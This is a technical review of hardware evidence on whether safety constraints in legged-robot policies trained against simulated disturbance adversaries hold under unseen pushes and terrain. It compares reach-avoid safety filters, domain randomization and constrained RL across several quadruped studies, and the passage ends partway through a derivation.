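# Hardware evidence on robot policies trained against simulated adversaries: do safety constraints hold under unseen disturbances?

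## Constraints, simulated adversaries and the meaning of "unseen"

Many legged robots, quadrotors (drones with four rotors) and robot arms run controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network. Many times a second, it reads sensor data such as joint angles and body tilt and outputs an action, such as a target angle for every joint. During training, a program also computes a reward at each step, a number that is high when the robot does what its designers want, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. For these robots, most of the training happens in a physics simulator, because an untrained policy falls over constantly and simulated falls don't damage hardware.

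A policy that scores well in simulation can still go wrong on a real robot. It may earn its reward by doing things the designers would never allow, such as driving a joint past its limit. The robot will also meet pushes, gusts, floors and motor quirks that differ from the simulated ones. To address both problems, some researchers write the limits as constraints, separate from the reward, and train the policy against a disturbance adversary, a second policy that learns which pushes or changes disrupt the first one most. Hardware tests are needed to determine whether the constraints then hold under disturbances that were absent from training. The results are easy to misjudge because "constraint", "worst case" and "unseen" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

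### Reward, cost and budget

A designer who wants a four-legged robot to walk fast without scraping its knees could put both goals into the reward, adding points for speed and subtracting points for each scrape. Training then trades speed against scrapes at a rate set by the coefficients, and the right rate is hard to guess. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, a project on six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, complain that rewards for walking often have ten or more terms and often take several months to tune.

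Their alternative gives each requirement a cost function of its own. The cost for body contact is 1 at any time step when something other than a foot touches the ground, and 0 otherwise. For joint limits, each joint outside its permitted range adds one divided by the number of joints. The designer then sets a cost budget *d* and asks for the best policy that stays within it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

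Here π is the policy, $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of rewards over a run and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected sum of costs. Both sums weight step *t* by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. This is the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formulation in the field. With several constraints, each has its own cost and budget.

A budget has a physical meaning that a reward coefficient lacks. To allow non-foot contact in at most a fraction *D* of time steps, Kim and colleagues set the budget to $D/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when γ is 0.99 and *D* is one percent. Joint limits can come directly from the manufacturer's description file and carry over from one robot to the next. Kim and colleagues used constraints more for this convenience than for safety.

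The budget limits the expected cost, and very different behavior can have the same expected cost. With a budget of 1, a robot that brushes the ground in one step out of a hundred in every run uses up the budget exactly, and so does a robot that walks cleanly in ninety-nine runs and spends the whole of the hundredth lying on its belly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) criticize the whole family of methods for this in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, saying that the methods average the danger at one state over the entire trajectory.

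One fix is to set the budget to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero rules out even rare violations. Most earlier work used positive budgets. Kim and colleagues considered zero for their body-contact constraint but chose a small positive number, because a policy that acts partly at random in a randomized simulator can hardly ever reach zero.

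### States the robot must never enter

The stricter formulation drops the average altogether. It starts from a failure set, the states a robot must never enter. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, define it for two four-legged robots as every state in which some part other than a foot touches the ground. In practice they watch the heights of twelve points, the eight corners of a box around the torso and the four knees, and count a fall when any of them drops too low. Their requirement, with *F* for the failure set, reads:

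$$x_k \notin F \quad \text{for every start } x_0 \in X_0,\ \text{every step } k \ge 0,\ \text{and every } w_0,\dots,w_k \in W$$

The state at step *k* is $x_k$, the permitted starting states are $X_0$, and $w_k$ is the disturbance at that step, drawn from a bounded set *W*. The condition contains no expectation, so a single fall from any permitted start, under any permitted sequence of pushes, violates it. Nguyen and colleagues borrow a term from automated driving and call the whole specification (disturbance bound, starting states and failure set) the operational design domain. They liken it to a contract with the public. An elevator, for example, is certified for all loads under 300 kg, not for 95 percent of them.

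A per-step requirement need not involve disturbances. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), for example, demands that the constraint hold at every single step, but in a world where each action has exactly one outcome. Adding *W* makes the problem harder, because keeping out of the failure set takes foresight. A robot that has tipped past the point of recovery has not touched the ground yet, and no action will save it. Li and colleagues therefore look for a smaller region, the robust invariant set, from which some policy can stay safe forever whatever the disturbance does. They find it by giving each state a value:

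$$V(x) = \max_{\pi} \, \min_{\mu} \, \min_{t} \; h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The function *h* measures the margin to a violation and turns negative when one occurs, and μ is the adversary's policy. The value is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot and the adversary both play optimally. Where the value is zero or more, the robot can stay safe. A safety filter can use such a calculation at run time. It lets the task policy act until the filter predicts a failure, then substitutes a fallback action. Nguyen and colleagues base their filter on a reach-avoid game, in which the robot must reach a stable stance without falling on the way.

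### Training against an opponent

These methods began with *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which took from control theory the idea that an error in a model affects the robot like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the foot behaves as though something were dragging it backwards. A program can therefore search over forces, even though nobody can list every way in which a simulator is wrong.

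In their walking task the adversary applies forces to both feet of a simulated two-legged walker, and its reward is the walker's reward with the sign flipped. Training alternates. The algorithm improves the walker for a while with the adversary frozen, then freezes the walker and improves the adversary, and so on. The goal is a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(x_t, u_t, w_t)\right], \qquad w_t = \mu(x_t) \in W$$

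where $u_t$ is the robot's action. The main setting is the adversary's strength, which is to say the size of *W*. At zero strength this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With too much strength the adversary always wins and training becomes unstable. The largest disturbance that the designers allow is the training bound, and much of what follows turns on it.

Pinto and colleagues worked only in simulation and used a reward but no constraint. Two later theory papers, *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximize the worst-case reward subject to a limit on the worst-case cost, with the worst case taken over a prescribed set of models. The model that gives the lowest reward may not be the one that gives the highest cost. For example, a headwind may slow a robot most, while a gust from the side may disturb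 its balance most. An adversary rewarded for lowering the task reward may therefore become very good at slowing the robot down but remain mediocre at toppling it.

The main rival is domain randomization, which has no adversary. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck while drawing 95 simulator parameters at random, among them the mass of each link, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Their objective is an average over the draws:

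$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\, J(\pi, \xi)\, \right]$$

with ξ standing for one draw of the parameters. A policy can do well on this average and badly in some corner of the range. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, stress the point: training may give up performance on one set of parameters to gain it on another.

Random draws also rarely find uncommon, harmful combinations. The adversary of Nguyen and colleagues chooses six numbers, which set the force and where on the torso it acts. Suppose a fall requires each number to be in the worst tenth of its range. A uniform random draw would meet that condition once in a million tries on average, and a sequence of such draws would be even rarer. A learned adversary can move towards the combination step by step.

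Randomization, however, has the advantage of breadth, since ninety-five parameters cover many conditions that a push on the torso does not. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) treat adversarial training as randomization that optimizes for the bad tail of the distribution instead of its mean. They judge that this caution is worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly. That seems about right, though in practice the two methods seldom cover the same conditions, so comparing them often also means comparing the conditions they cover.

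### From the worst case to every case

The case for adversarial training is that a policy able to withstand the worst disturbance in *W* can withstand every other disturbance in *W*, so there is no need to try them all. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on three assumptions.

The adversary has to find the worst case, but neural-network training does not guarantee that it will. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary probably plays below its best in some regions of the state space, where the filter may then pass an action that leads to a fall. They would not rely on the method alone in a system where failure is unacceptable. Vinitsky and colleagues describe how using a single adversary can go wrong even when training appears to succeed. In their example, a robot walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always blows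 the same way in any given state, so the robot learns to lean against that wind. When the adversary is removed, the robot still leans and may fall. Adding random noise to the adversary's output does not solve the problem, because the gusts then roughly cancel out. The robot needs to learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side, so Vinitsky and colleagues use a population of adversaries and draw a new one for each run.

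The disturbance also has to lie in *W*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, states the guarantee as the highest worst-case return over all models in the uncertainty set, and the guarantee applies only within that set. A policy trained against 50 N may perform very well at 60 N or fail at 51 N, but the theory does not cover either case.

The last assumption is easier to overlook. The worst case is defined in the simulator, so the argument applies to the real robot only if, at each step, the robot moves to a state that the simulated one could have reached under some disturbance in *W*. This condition is the precise form of the original insight about friction and extra forces, and it shows how a modest set of pushes can cover some errors nobody anticipated. But a force on the torso cannot in general reproduce the effect of a knee motor that delivers less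 torque than the policy commanded.

### Four tests of one robot

Suppose a team trains a four-legged robot in simulation on flat ground, against an adversary that can push its torso with up to 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg. (Nguyen and colleagues trained their robots under this bound.) Four test conditions on the real robot would then provide evidence about quite different claims.

| Test condition | Relation to training | Does the max-min argument cover it? |
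|---|---|---|
| A 45 N pull from an angle that no training run happened to include | Inside the bound | Yes, if the adversary found the worst case and the simulator is accurate |
| A 70 N pull | Same kind, larger | No |
| Rough ground | Another kind | Only where its effect matches a push within the bound |
| Motor behaviour that the simulator omits | Sim-to-real gap | Only where its effect matches a push within the bound |

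The adversary was free to choose the 45 N pull, so that pull is not an unseen disturbance as the term is used here, even though it is new in the everyday sense and papers sometimes present such tests as generalization. The other three disturbances are unseen. The method is supposed to make the robot survive the 45 N pull, so a fall there counts heavily against it. A few survivals count less in its favor, because a person with a rope is a much weaker opponent than the adversary, which can change the force at every step and time it for the worst moment of the stride.

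The force of a pull is also only a rough measure of how hard it is to withstand. A sideways pull of 45 N while two feet are in the air may well be harder to withstand than a steady 70 N pull from behind. If a robot withstands 70 N, the reason may be adversarial training, or it may be the robot's weight and wide stance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing a comparison policy on the same robot.

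Unlike the other conditions, motor behaviour is something no experimenter can switch off. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that most simulators assume a motor delivers the commanded torque at once. Real motors lag, and they have dead zones (small commands that produce no motion) and backlash (play in the gears). Battery voltage also drops under load, which lowers the maximum torque just when joints accelerate hard. Recovering from a shove requires this kind of rapid leg movement, so the simulator's error is likely to be largest when safety depends on the motors. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robotic grasping, describes the same mismatch between commanded actions and the forces that real motors exert. He and Xu recall a walking robot from 2018 for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough until the engineers had improved the motor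 model.

Every hardware trial therefore also tests the sim-to-real gap. If the robot falls at 45 N, the adversary may have missed the worst case or the simulator may have been wrong, and the fall alone does not show which.

### Which studies bear on the question

A study answers the question in full only if it has an explicit constraint, a learned adversary in training, and hardware trials that measure whether the constraint holds. Nguyen and colleagues meet all three conditions, but many studies meet only two. Kim and colleagues test constrained policies on real robots, but they randomize the simulator instead of training an adversary, so their trials can show that constraints hold on hardware but not what an adversary adds. Li and colleagues use a constraint and a learned adversary, but test only on simulated control tasks. Other groups train against an adversary and run real robots, but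 measure how closely the robot follows its commands instead of whether it satisfies a constraint.

The usual measure of transfer, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the performance gap, is the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. It does not include costs. A robot could walk as fast in the laboratory as in simulation but hit its knees twice as often, and its performance gap would still be zero.

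## Pull tests on quadrupeds trained against a safety adversary

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether two quadrupeds, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2, could avoid falling when pulled by a rope as they walked, and recorded the force in the rope. Both robots ran a safety filter trained against an adversary limited to 50 N of force, so comparing the readings with that limit shows roughly which pulls the training should have covered. Later papers from overlapping groups at Princeton and Johns Hopkins changed the training algorithm, the filter and the definition of success, and most of them tested on the real Go2 again.

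### Turning a fall into a number

A learning algorithm needs to know how close the robot came to falling as well as whether it fell. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compute a safety margin from the heights *z*, in meters, of the eight torso corners and four knees:

$$g(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_i z^{\text{corner}}_i - 0.10,\;\; \min_i z^{\text{knee}}_i - 0.05 \Big\}$$

The margin is negative if any torso corner is below 10 cm or any knee is below 5 cm. A second function, the target margin ℓ, is zero or more when the robot stands low and nearly still. The robot's velocity must be at most 0.2 m/s along each axis and its rotation at most 10 degrees per second about each axis, with no foot above 5 cm and no torso corner above 40 cm. From this stance, a simple controller that holds the legs in position can keep the robot upright.

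The low stance solves a practical problem. Nobody can simulate a robot forever to check that it never falls, but a simulation of a few seconds can check whether it reaches a state where it can safely stop. The outcome of a game of *H* steps is

$$J = \max_{0 \le \tau \le H} \; \min\Big\{ \ell(x_\tau),\; \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} g(x_s) \Big\}$$

and the robot wins if *J* is zero or more. Suppose that over three steps ℓ is −0.3, −0.1 and 0.02, while *g* is 0.08, 0.03 and 0.05. The robot reaches the target at the last step, its smallest safety margin on the way was 0.03, and *J* is 0.02. If *g* had dipped to −0.01 at the middle step, *J* would be −0.01, a loss, even though the robot ended in the same stance.

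Both sides act at every step, so the calculation of the best achievable outcome runs backwards from the end of the game:

$$V_k(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{w \in W}\,\min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max\big\{ \ell(x),\; V_{k+1}(f(x,u,w)) \big\} \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = \min\{\ell(x),\, g(x)\}$$

Here *f* is the simulator, which returns the next state. The inner maximum takes the larger of two values, one for being at the target now and one for reaching it later. The minimum with *g* ensures that later success cannot make up for a fall now. Because the minimum over *w* is inside the maximum over *u*, the adversary picks its force after the robot has chosen an action, so the robot needs an action that works against every force the adversary can choose. The robot has a winning strategy in this reach-avoid game from any state where $V_0$ is zero or more.

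### Training three networks together

A computer can solve such an equation on a grid for systems with five or six state variables, but the quadrupeds have 36: six numbers for the position and orientation of the torso, twelve joint angles, and the rate of change of each. Nguyen and colleagues instead adapted a method from *ISAACS* (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), a 2022 paper by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac. The method trains three neural networks together: a controller that chooses the action *u*, an adversary that chooses the force *w*, and a critic *Q*(*x*, *u*, *w*) that estimates the value of the state *x* in which they make those choices.

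Training repeats a short cycle. The simulator plays some steps of a match and stores, for each step, the state, both sides' choices, the next state and its two margins. The algorithm then draws stored steps at random and moves the critic's estimate towards

$$y = \gamma \,\min\big\{ g',\, \max\{\ell',\, Q(x',u',w')\} \big\} + (1-\gamma)\,\min\{\ell',\, g'\}$$

where the primes mark the next step. The first term is the value equation with the critic's current estimate in place of the exact value, and the second treats the game as if it ended right there. Next, the algorithm adjusts the controller to raise *Q* and the adversary to lower it. Both get a bonus for randomness, which fades as training goes on, so that they try out varied moves early. The controller can update less often than the adversary, which gives the adversary time to find its current weaknesses. A leaderboard of earlier controllers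 and adversaries can also keep either side from specializing against its latest opponent, the problem that Vinitsky and colleagues illustrated with wind.

In the original ISAACS game, the controller had no target to reach and only had to avoid failure. Its developers tested it on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough that they could compare the results with an exact solution. The *ISAACS poster* reports that a filter that bounded everything the disturbance could do had no violations, while filters that relied on the critic or on a single simulated match occasionally failed. Nguyen and colleagues accept that risk on the quadrupeds because filters with these bounds intervene much more often than necessary.

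Adding the target mattered a great deal on the S40. Controllers trained only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped the robot over almost at once, before anyone had pulled the rope. Controllers trained on a plain reward of +1 at the target and −1 for a fall did the same.

### Simulating a match before accepting an action

While the robot walks, the filter repeatedly simulates matches from the robot's current state. In each match, the task policy takes the first action, the fallback then takes over, and the trained adversary pushes throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the low stance within 300 steps (three seconds) without falling, the filter leaves the task policy in control. Otherwise it switches the real robot to the fallback, which uses the trained controller until the robot is in the low stance and then holds the legs in fixed positions. One core of a laptop processor ran these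 matches and sent the filter's decisions to the robot by radio, about three and a half times a second.

A simpler filter would skip the match and intervene whenever the critic's estimate drops below a threshold, but Nguyen and colleagues found the critic often unreliable or too cautious. The match uses the same fallback that the real robot would run, so the adversary's moves are the only guess, apart from errors in the simulator itself. A simulated fall proves that some permitted force can topple the simulated robot, but a simulated win doesn't prove that none can, since a stronger adversary might have found a force that the trained one missed.

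The target also makes the filter more cautious when simulations are short. With a horizon of ten steps, the simulated robot seldom has time to reach the low stance, so the filter intervenes often. In a simulated comparison, it still prevented every fall at that horizon. A version that checked only for falls within the horizon had more accidents at short horizons than the task policy had without a filter.

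### The S40 on flat ground and on foam

In the main experiment, the S40 walked towards a goal on flat ground while a person pulled the rope. Nguyen and colleagues did ten runs each with the gameplay filter, a critic-based filter, and the task policy alone, which was a handwritten gait. They counted any continuous force of at least 10 N as a pull, and pulls at least a second apart as separate. In another test, the robot crossed a 2-by-4-meter patch with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two memory foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high.

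| Controller on the S40 | Fall-free runs with pulls | Pulls withstood | Peak up to 55 N | Peak above 55 N | Fall-free runs on irregular terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7/10 | 53/56 | 33/35 | 20/21 | 10/10 |
| Critic-based filter | 4/10 | 22/28 | 10/15 | 12/13 | 5/10 |
| Task policy alone | 0/10 | 6/16 | 1/5 | 5/11 | 5/10 |

Nguyen and colleagues report the pulls within 110 percent of the training bound, allowing for a 10 percent error, and the column for larger pulls is the total minus these. They caution that nobody could reproduce identical pulls and that the comparison between controllers is rough. Even so, the difference between seven safe runs and none is hard to attribute to luck. It shows that the filter as a whole works on a real robot, but it is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the critic came from the same kind of training and its filter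 let the robot fall in six of ten runs. The two filters differ mainly in how they decide when to intervene.

The worst-case claim applies to pulls within the force bound. Two falls in 35 pulls fail the elevator standard that Nguyen and colleagues set themselves. Both pulls that caused falls may have slightly exceeded the limit, since the lowest peak force in any failed run was 52.7 N, but that peak may have come from an earlier pull in the run. The falls are compatible with a weakness that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the adversary sometimes plays suboptimally. Because of this weakness, they would not put the method "in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system". In simulation, an adversary trained specifically against the finished filter beat it in 97 percent of games.

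In the table, the critic-based filter withstood 12 of 13 large pulls but only 10 of 15 small ones, and the task policy also did better against large pulls, probably because a fall cuts the pull short. If a person is building up to 70 N and the robot falls at 45 N, the pull is recorded as 45 N. Large pulls are therefore ones that the robot had already survived at 45 N. If every pull built up gradually, it makes more sense to count falls at up to 55 N against all pulls, which gives 2 in 56 for the gameplay filter, 5 in 28 for the critic-based filter and 4 in 16 for the task policy. The order stays the same, but the critic-based filter's lead over the task policy alone shrinks, with falls in 18 percent of pulls against 25 percent.

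The irregular terrain is a better test of unseen disturbances, since the adversary never changed the floor and the robot had no camera. The filter simulated its matches on flat ground while the real robot stood on foam, yet it completed all ten runs. Its runs took two and a half times as long as the successful runs of the task policy, and slower walking may account for part of the gain. More frequent intervention can't explain the gain, because the critic-based filter intervened slightly more often (in 22 percent of time steps against 19) and fell in half its runs.

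### The Go2 against its maker's controller

The task policy alone fell in all ten runs on the Go2, once under a peak force of only 15.3 N. With the gameplay filter added, the robot stayed up in eight of ten runs, including all five in which the force stayed within the 50 N bound. Both falls came at more than twice that bound, and in one run the robot withstood 215 N. To adapt the method to the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues only swapped in the manufacturer's model and added the foot-contact sensors that the S40 lacks. They kept all the training settings.

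Unitree's built-in walking controller is a more demanding comparison. Like the filter, it stayed up in all five runs within 50 N, and it stayed up in seven of ten runs overall. The filter's advantage is therefore one run among the stronger pulls, where it stayed up in three of five and the built-in controller in two of five. The pull forces also differed between the two controllers. The built-in controller withstood pulls of up to 134.7 N, and its lowest failed peak was 94.3 N, against 104.4 N for the filter.

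The average peak force in the safe runs was 42.4 N for the filter and 23.9 N for the built-in controller, which suggests that the filter faced harder pulling. However, these can't be averages over runs, because the built-in controller's seven safe runs include one at 134.7 N and another above 50 N, and so would average at least 26 N. They may be averages over individual pulls. Either way, the Go2 runs show that the filter can compensate for a poor gait, but not that it is more robust than a good commercial controller, which may not have been trained against a safety adversary.

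### Maximum force and the fixed stance

Only one of the hardware tests compares adversarial training with domain randomization. In it, Nguyen and colleagues pulled the S40 from the left and the right, at low angles (about −6 to 23 degrees) and high ones (29 to 57 degrees), and recorded the largest force each policy withstood.

| Policy on the S40 | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
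|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid training with domain randomization | 46.4 N | 43.0 N | 57.2 N | 72.1 N |
| Task policy (handwritten gait) | 83.2 N | 96.9 N | 82.8 N | 59.0 N |
| Adversarially trained controller alone | 100.5 N | 150.3 N | 121.6 N | 121.9 N |
| Complete fallback (trained controller, then fixed stance) | 87.1 N | 61.1 N | 99.3 N | 59.1 N |
| Fixed stance alone | 151.9 N | 173.7 N | 140.3 N | 142.6 N |

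Nguyen and colleagues label the randomized baseline "RARL + DR", but RARL here stands for reach-avoid reinforcement learning, not the robust adversarial reinforcement learning of Pinto and colleagues. The baseline's training uses the same game, with random disturbances in place of a trained opponent. When pushed from the left, the baseline failed below 50 N, the bound for adversarial training. The adversarially trained controller withstood between 1.7 and 3.5 times as much force as the baseline, depending on the direction. This fits the argument that random sampling seldom finds the worst push.

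The paper's text says that this controller can withstand "150N from all directions", but the table lists 150 N in only one of four directions and between 100 and 122 N in the others. According to a footnote, entries are lower limits where the robot moved along with the rope and ten attempts produced no larger force. The controller might therefore have withstood more, but no test showed it staying up under 150 N from the other three directions.

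The more serious problem is that the filter doesn't use this controller alone. Its complete fallback switches to the fixed stance once the robot is low and still, and this combination withstood only 59 to 99 N, less than either part alone in every direction. It did worse than the randomized baseline on pulls from the upper right, and much worse than the handwritten gait on pulls from the upper left. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why. The switch may unsettle the robot in the middle of a pull, or the difference may be chance, since the table gives only one maximum for each direction. The figures of 100 to 150 N are for the controller alone, and the complete fallback that protected the walking robot had a smaller and less consistent advantage over domain randomization.

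The fixed stance, which involves no learning, withstood the most force in every direction. A robot with four feet planted and its torso low is hard to tip over, whereas a walking robot loses support each time it lifts a foot. Maximum force therefore favors robots that don't walk. A filter that froze the legs at the first tug would do very well on this measure, even though the robot would never reach a goal. The S40 runs with a goal are more informative because they also include a measure of progress. In those runs, the gameplay filter took over in 17 percent of time steps, and in its safe runs the robot reached the goal about as fast as with the critic-based filter.

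The force also depends on how the robot responds. Tension builds in a rope only if something resists, so a robot that steps along with the pull may never experience a large force, even though giving way may be its best response. A stiff robot will show higher readings with the same person pulling.

A worst-case claim should also be based on the smallest force that makes the robot fall, not the maximum it withstands, which can be much higher. The handwritten gait withstood 59 to 97 N at its best, but in the walking test it fell during a run in which the force never exceeded 41.4 N.

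### A better training algorithm and one plotted pull

If some falls happen because the adversary plays below its best, an obvious remedy is to improve the training. ISAACS updates its three networks one at a time, treating the other two as fixed, and such training can cycle without converging. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats the critic as a leader whose updates account for how the controller and the adversary will respond. The adversary also learns faster than the controller, so it can keep up with the controller's changes. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, training converges to a minimax equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

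The proof is local, so it doesn't guarantee that training will start close enough to the equilibrium, or that the adversary there has found the worst disturbance overall. A very different attack may work better even when no small change would improve the adversary. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the new algorithm produces more robust controllers.

For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues trained one policy with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, each for 1.5 million steps with the same 50 N bound. They ran both on the Go2 inside a value-based filter while a person pulled the robot from various angles. The MAGICS policy kept the robot up for the full 25-second test, in which the pulling force peaked above 120 N. The ISAACS policy failed under a peak force below 120 N.

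Wang and colleagues conclude that their policies are "consistently" better than the earlier method, but their hardware evidence is one plotted test per policy. The person pulling could not repeat the same pull, and a pull with a lower peak force may be harder to withstand if it comes at a worse moment or angle. The 120 N pull is also weaker than some in earlier Go2 tests, where Unitree's built-in controller once withstood 134.7 N and the gameplay filter, with ISAACS training, withstood 215 N. The plotted test shows that a policy trained at 50 N can survive more than twice that force, but this evidence isn't enough to rank the two training algorithms.

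Strangely, the critic's loss function in *MAGICS* contains the safety margin but no target margin. If training used the formula as printed, the Go2 walked with a controller trained only to avoid failure, like the one that flipped the S40 over. The robots and algorithms differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the target may not be as necessary as the S40 result suggested.

### From avoiding a fall to staying on the far side

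Two papers from 2026 pursue this choice of game further. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, went back to the game without a target and changed how the filter intervenes. Instead of switching abruptly to a fallback, their filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's that satisfies

$$\min_{w \in W} Q(x,u,w) \;\ge\; \beta(V(x))$$

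The function β never exceeds its argument and sets how much of the current safety margin the robot may use up in one step. The filter can therefore make small corrections early, while a switching filter intervenes only when the margin is nearly gone. In 50 simulated trials against a learned adversary, the quadruped stayed safe every time with this filter, in 38 percent of trials with a switching filter based on the value function, and in 16 percent with no filter. Oh and colleagues did not run the quadruped on hardware. The two filters differ only in how they intervene, so the result suggests that a robot can fall often even with a useful critic.

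A robot that has to get somewhere must do more than avoid failure. In *Winning a Won Game* (September 2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues had a Go2 jump across a 25 cm gap. In this task, a robot with a reach-avoid filter can touch down on the far side, count as having arrived, and then fall over. This weakness didn't matter in the pull tests, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a target stance that a simple controller could hold, so reaching it amounted to staying safe.

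Their requirement, strict reach-avoid-stay, is that the robot reach the target without failing and never leave it after the first entry. Training has two stages. The first computes a stay value, the largest margin that the robot can maintain forever against the worst permitted disturbance if it must both avoid failure and remain in the target:

$$V_S(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \ell(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w \in W} V_S(f(x,u,w)) \Big\}$$

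The second stage is a reach-avoid game with $V_S$ in place of ℓ. The robot has to reach a state from which it can stay in the target, and entering the target in any other state counts as a failure. For the jump, the robot must cross with a speed and posture that allow a stable landing.

In simulation, an adversary pushed the torso with up to 30 N in any direction, and each filter ran for 1,000 episodes. With the new filter, the robot crossed, landed and stayed up in 86.9 percent of episodes, compared with 63.3 percent for the reach-avoid filter. Like the fixed stance, a filter that only avoided failure usually kept the robot safe but rarely let it do its task. The robot stayed safe in 85.6 percent of episodes but jumped across in only 0.8 percent.

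The mathematical guarantee covers every permitted disturbance, but only for exact value functions, and Oh and colleagues say that it doesn't automatically extend to learned ones. In their simulation, the new filter failed in about 13 percent of episodes, which gives some idea of how far the learned version falls short of the guarantee.

The evidence from the real Go2 is thin. A series of photographs shows the robot crossing the gap, landing and staying upright, and a single sentence describes the result. Oh and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, so the jump shows that the policy can work on hardware at least once but doesn't establish a success rate. They also report no pushes on the real robot. The 30 N forces were applied only in simulation, and the pictures of the other two filters failing also come from simulation.

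### A person as the opponent

Another paper from September 2026 does report counted hardware trials, although nobody pulled on the robot. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 to play a touchdown game in which an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. The robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its constraints go well beyond non-foot contact.

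Training again had two stages. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter with MAGICS against a worst-case opponent, then trained the task policy with that filter in place so that the policy learned to play without constantly triggering interventions. The real robot ran the same filter, in the form that corrects actions gently. For comparison, they trained four policies without a filter. Two had a budget for violations. One enforced it with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each training update, and the other with a Lagrangian penalty, whose weight adapts during training. Of the remaining two, one had a fixed penalty in the reward and the other ended the episode at each violation. All five policies had the same domain randomization, and each played ten rounds in each role against a person.

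| Method | Safe as attacker | Touchdowns | Safe as defender | Held out until time | Safe rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inside the filter | 8/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 6/10 | 5/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 69.7% |
| Reward penalty | 3/10 | 3/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 68.9% |
| CPO | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 46.9% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 2/10 | 2/10 | 6/10 | 1/10 | 67.6% |

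A human opponent is a fairly strong example of an unseen disturbance, because the policies had trained only against simulated robots. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy's expected cost depends on the situations its opponent creates, so a policy that stays within its cost budget against its training partners may exceed it against someone new. Their trials are consistent with this, but CPO was already unsafe in 53 percent of the simulated games and the Lagrangian policy in 32 percent, so at least some of these policies' safety problems began before the trials with people.

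The filtered policy was safe in 17 of 20 hardware rounds, or 85 percent. This is close to its simulated rate, but the two rates were measured against different opponents, and three failures in 20 rounds is far from a guarantee of safety. CPO had a perfect safety record as a defender but a task score of zero. According to Wu and colleagues, the robot wandered passively across the field and never got close enough to the attacker to break a rule.

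The person ran faster against the filtered policy than against the others and, when defending, accelerated much harder, with a mean peak of 5.83 m/s² compared with at most 3.17 m/s². Conditions were therefore unequal here too, but probably to the filtered policy's disadvantage, since a person has little reason to sprint against a weak opponent.

The hardware trials don't show how much of the advantage came from the filter, because none of the other four policies had one on the real robot. In simulation, Wu and colleagues added the filter to the policies after training. In the attack-and-defense game, this raised CPO's safe rate from 46.9 to 71.4 percent, but the early-termination policy's rate stayed at about 69 percent. The policy trained with the filter from the start reached 87.9 percent.

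## Trials that count constraint violations on the real robot

A robot can stay upright for a whole run while its joints press towards their stops and its motors exceed their torque limits. Both problems show up in sensor logs but not in a count of falls. Researchers can add up the logged violations and compare the total with the limit the policy was trained under.

*SPiDR* (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization; As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a quadruped and a small race car. Its training method uses ordinary domain randomization, with no learned adversary, and adds to the cost wherever the simulator is likely to be wrong.

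### How much cost a simulator can miss

Suppose a policy stays within its budget on average over all the randomized simulators. Its cost on the real robot may still be higher, and As and colleagues derive a limit on the excess. To see where the limit comes from, imagine a run that follows the simulator for the first *k* steps and real physics from then on. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single real step with a simulated one. The robot then arrives in a slightly different state, and the cost still to come changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two arrival states, where *L* is the steepest rate at which future cost varies with the state. Moving the switch from the start of the run to the end turns a real run into a simulated one, and the changes add up to

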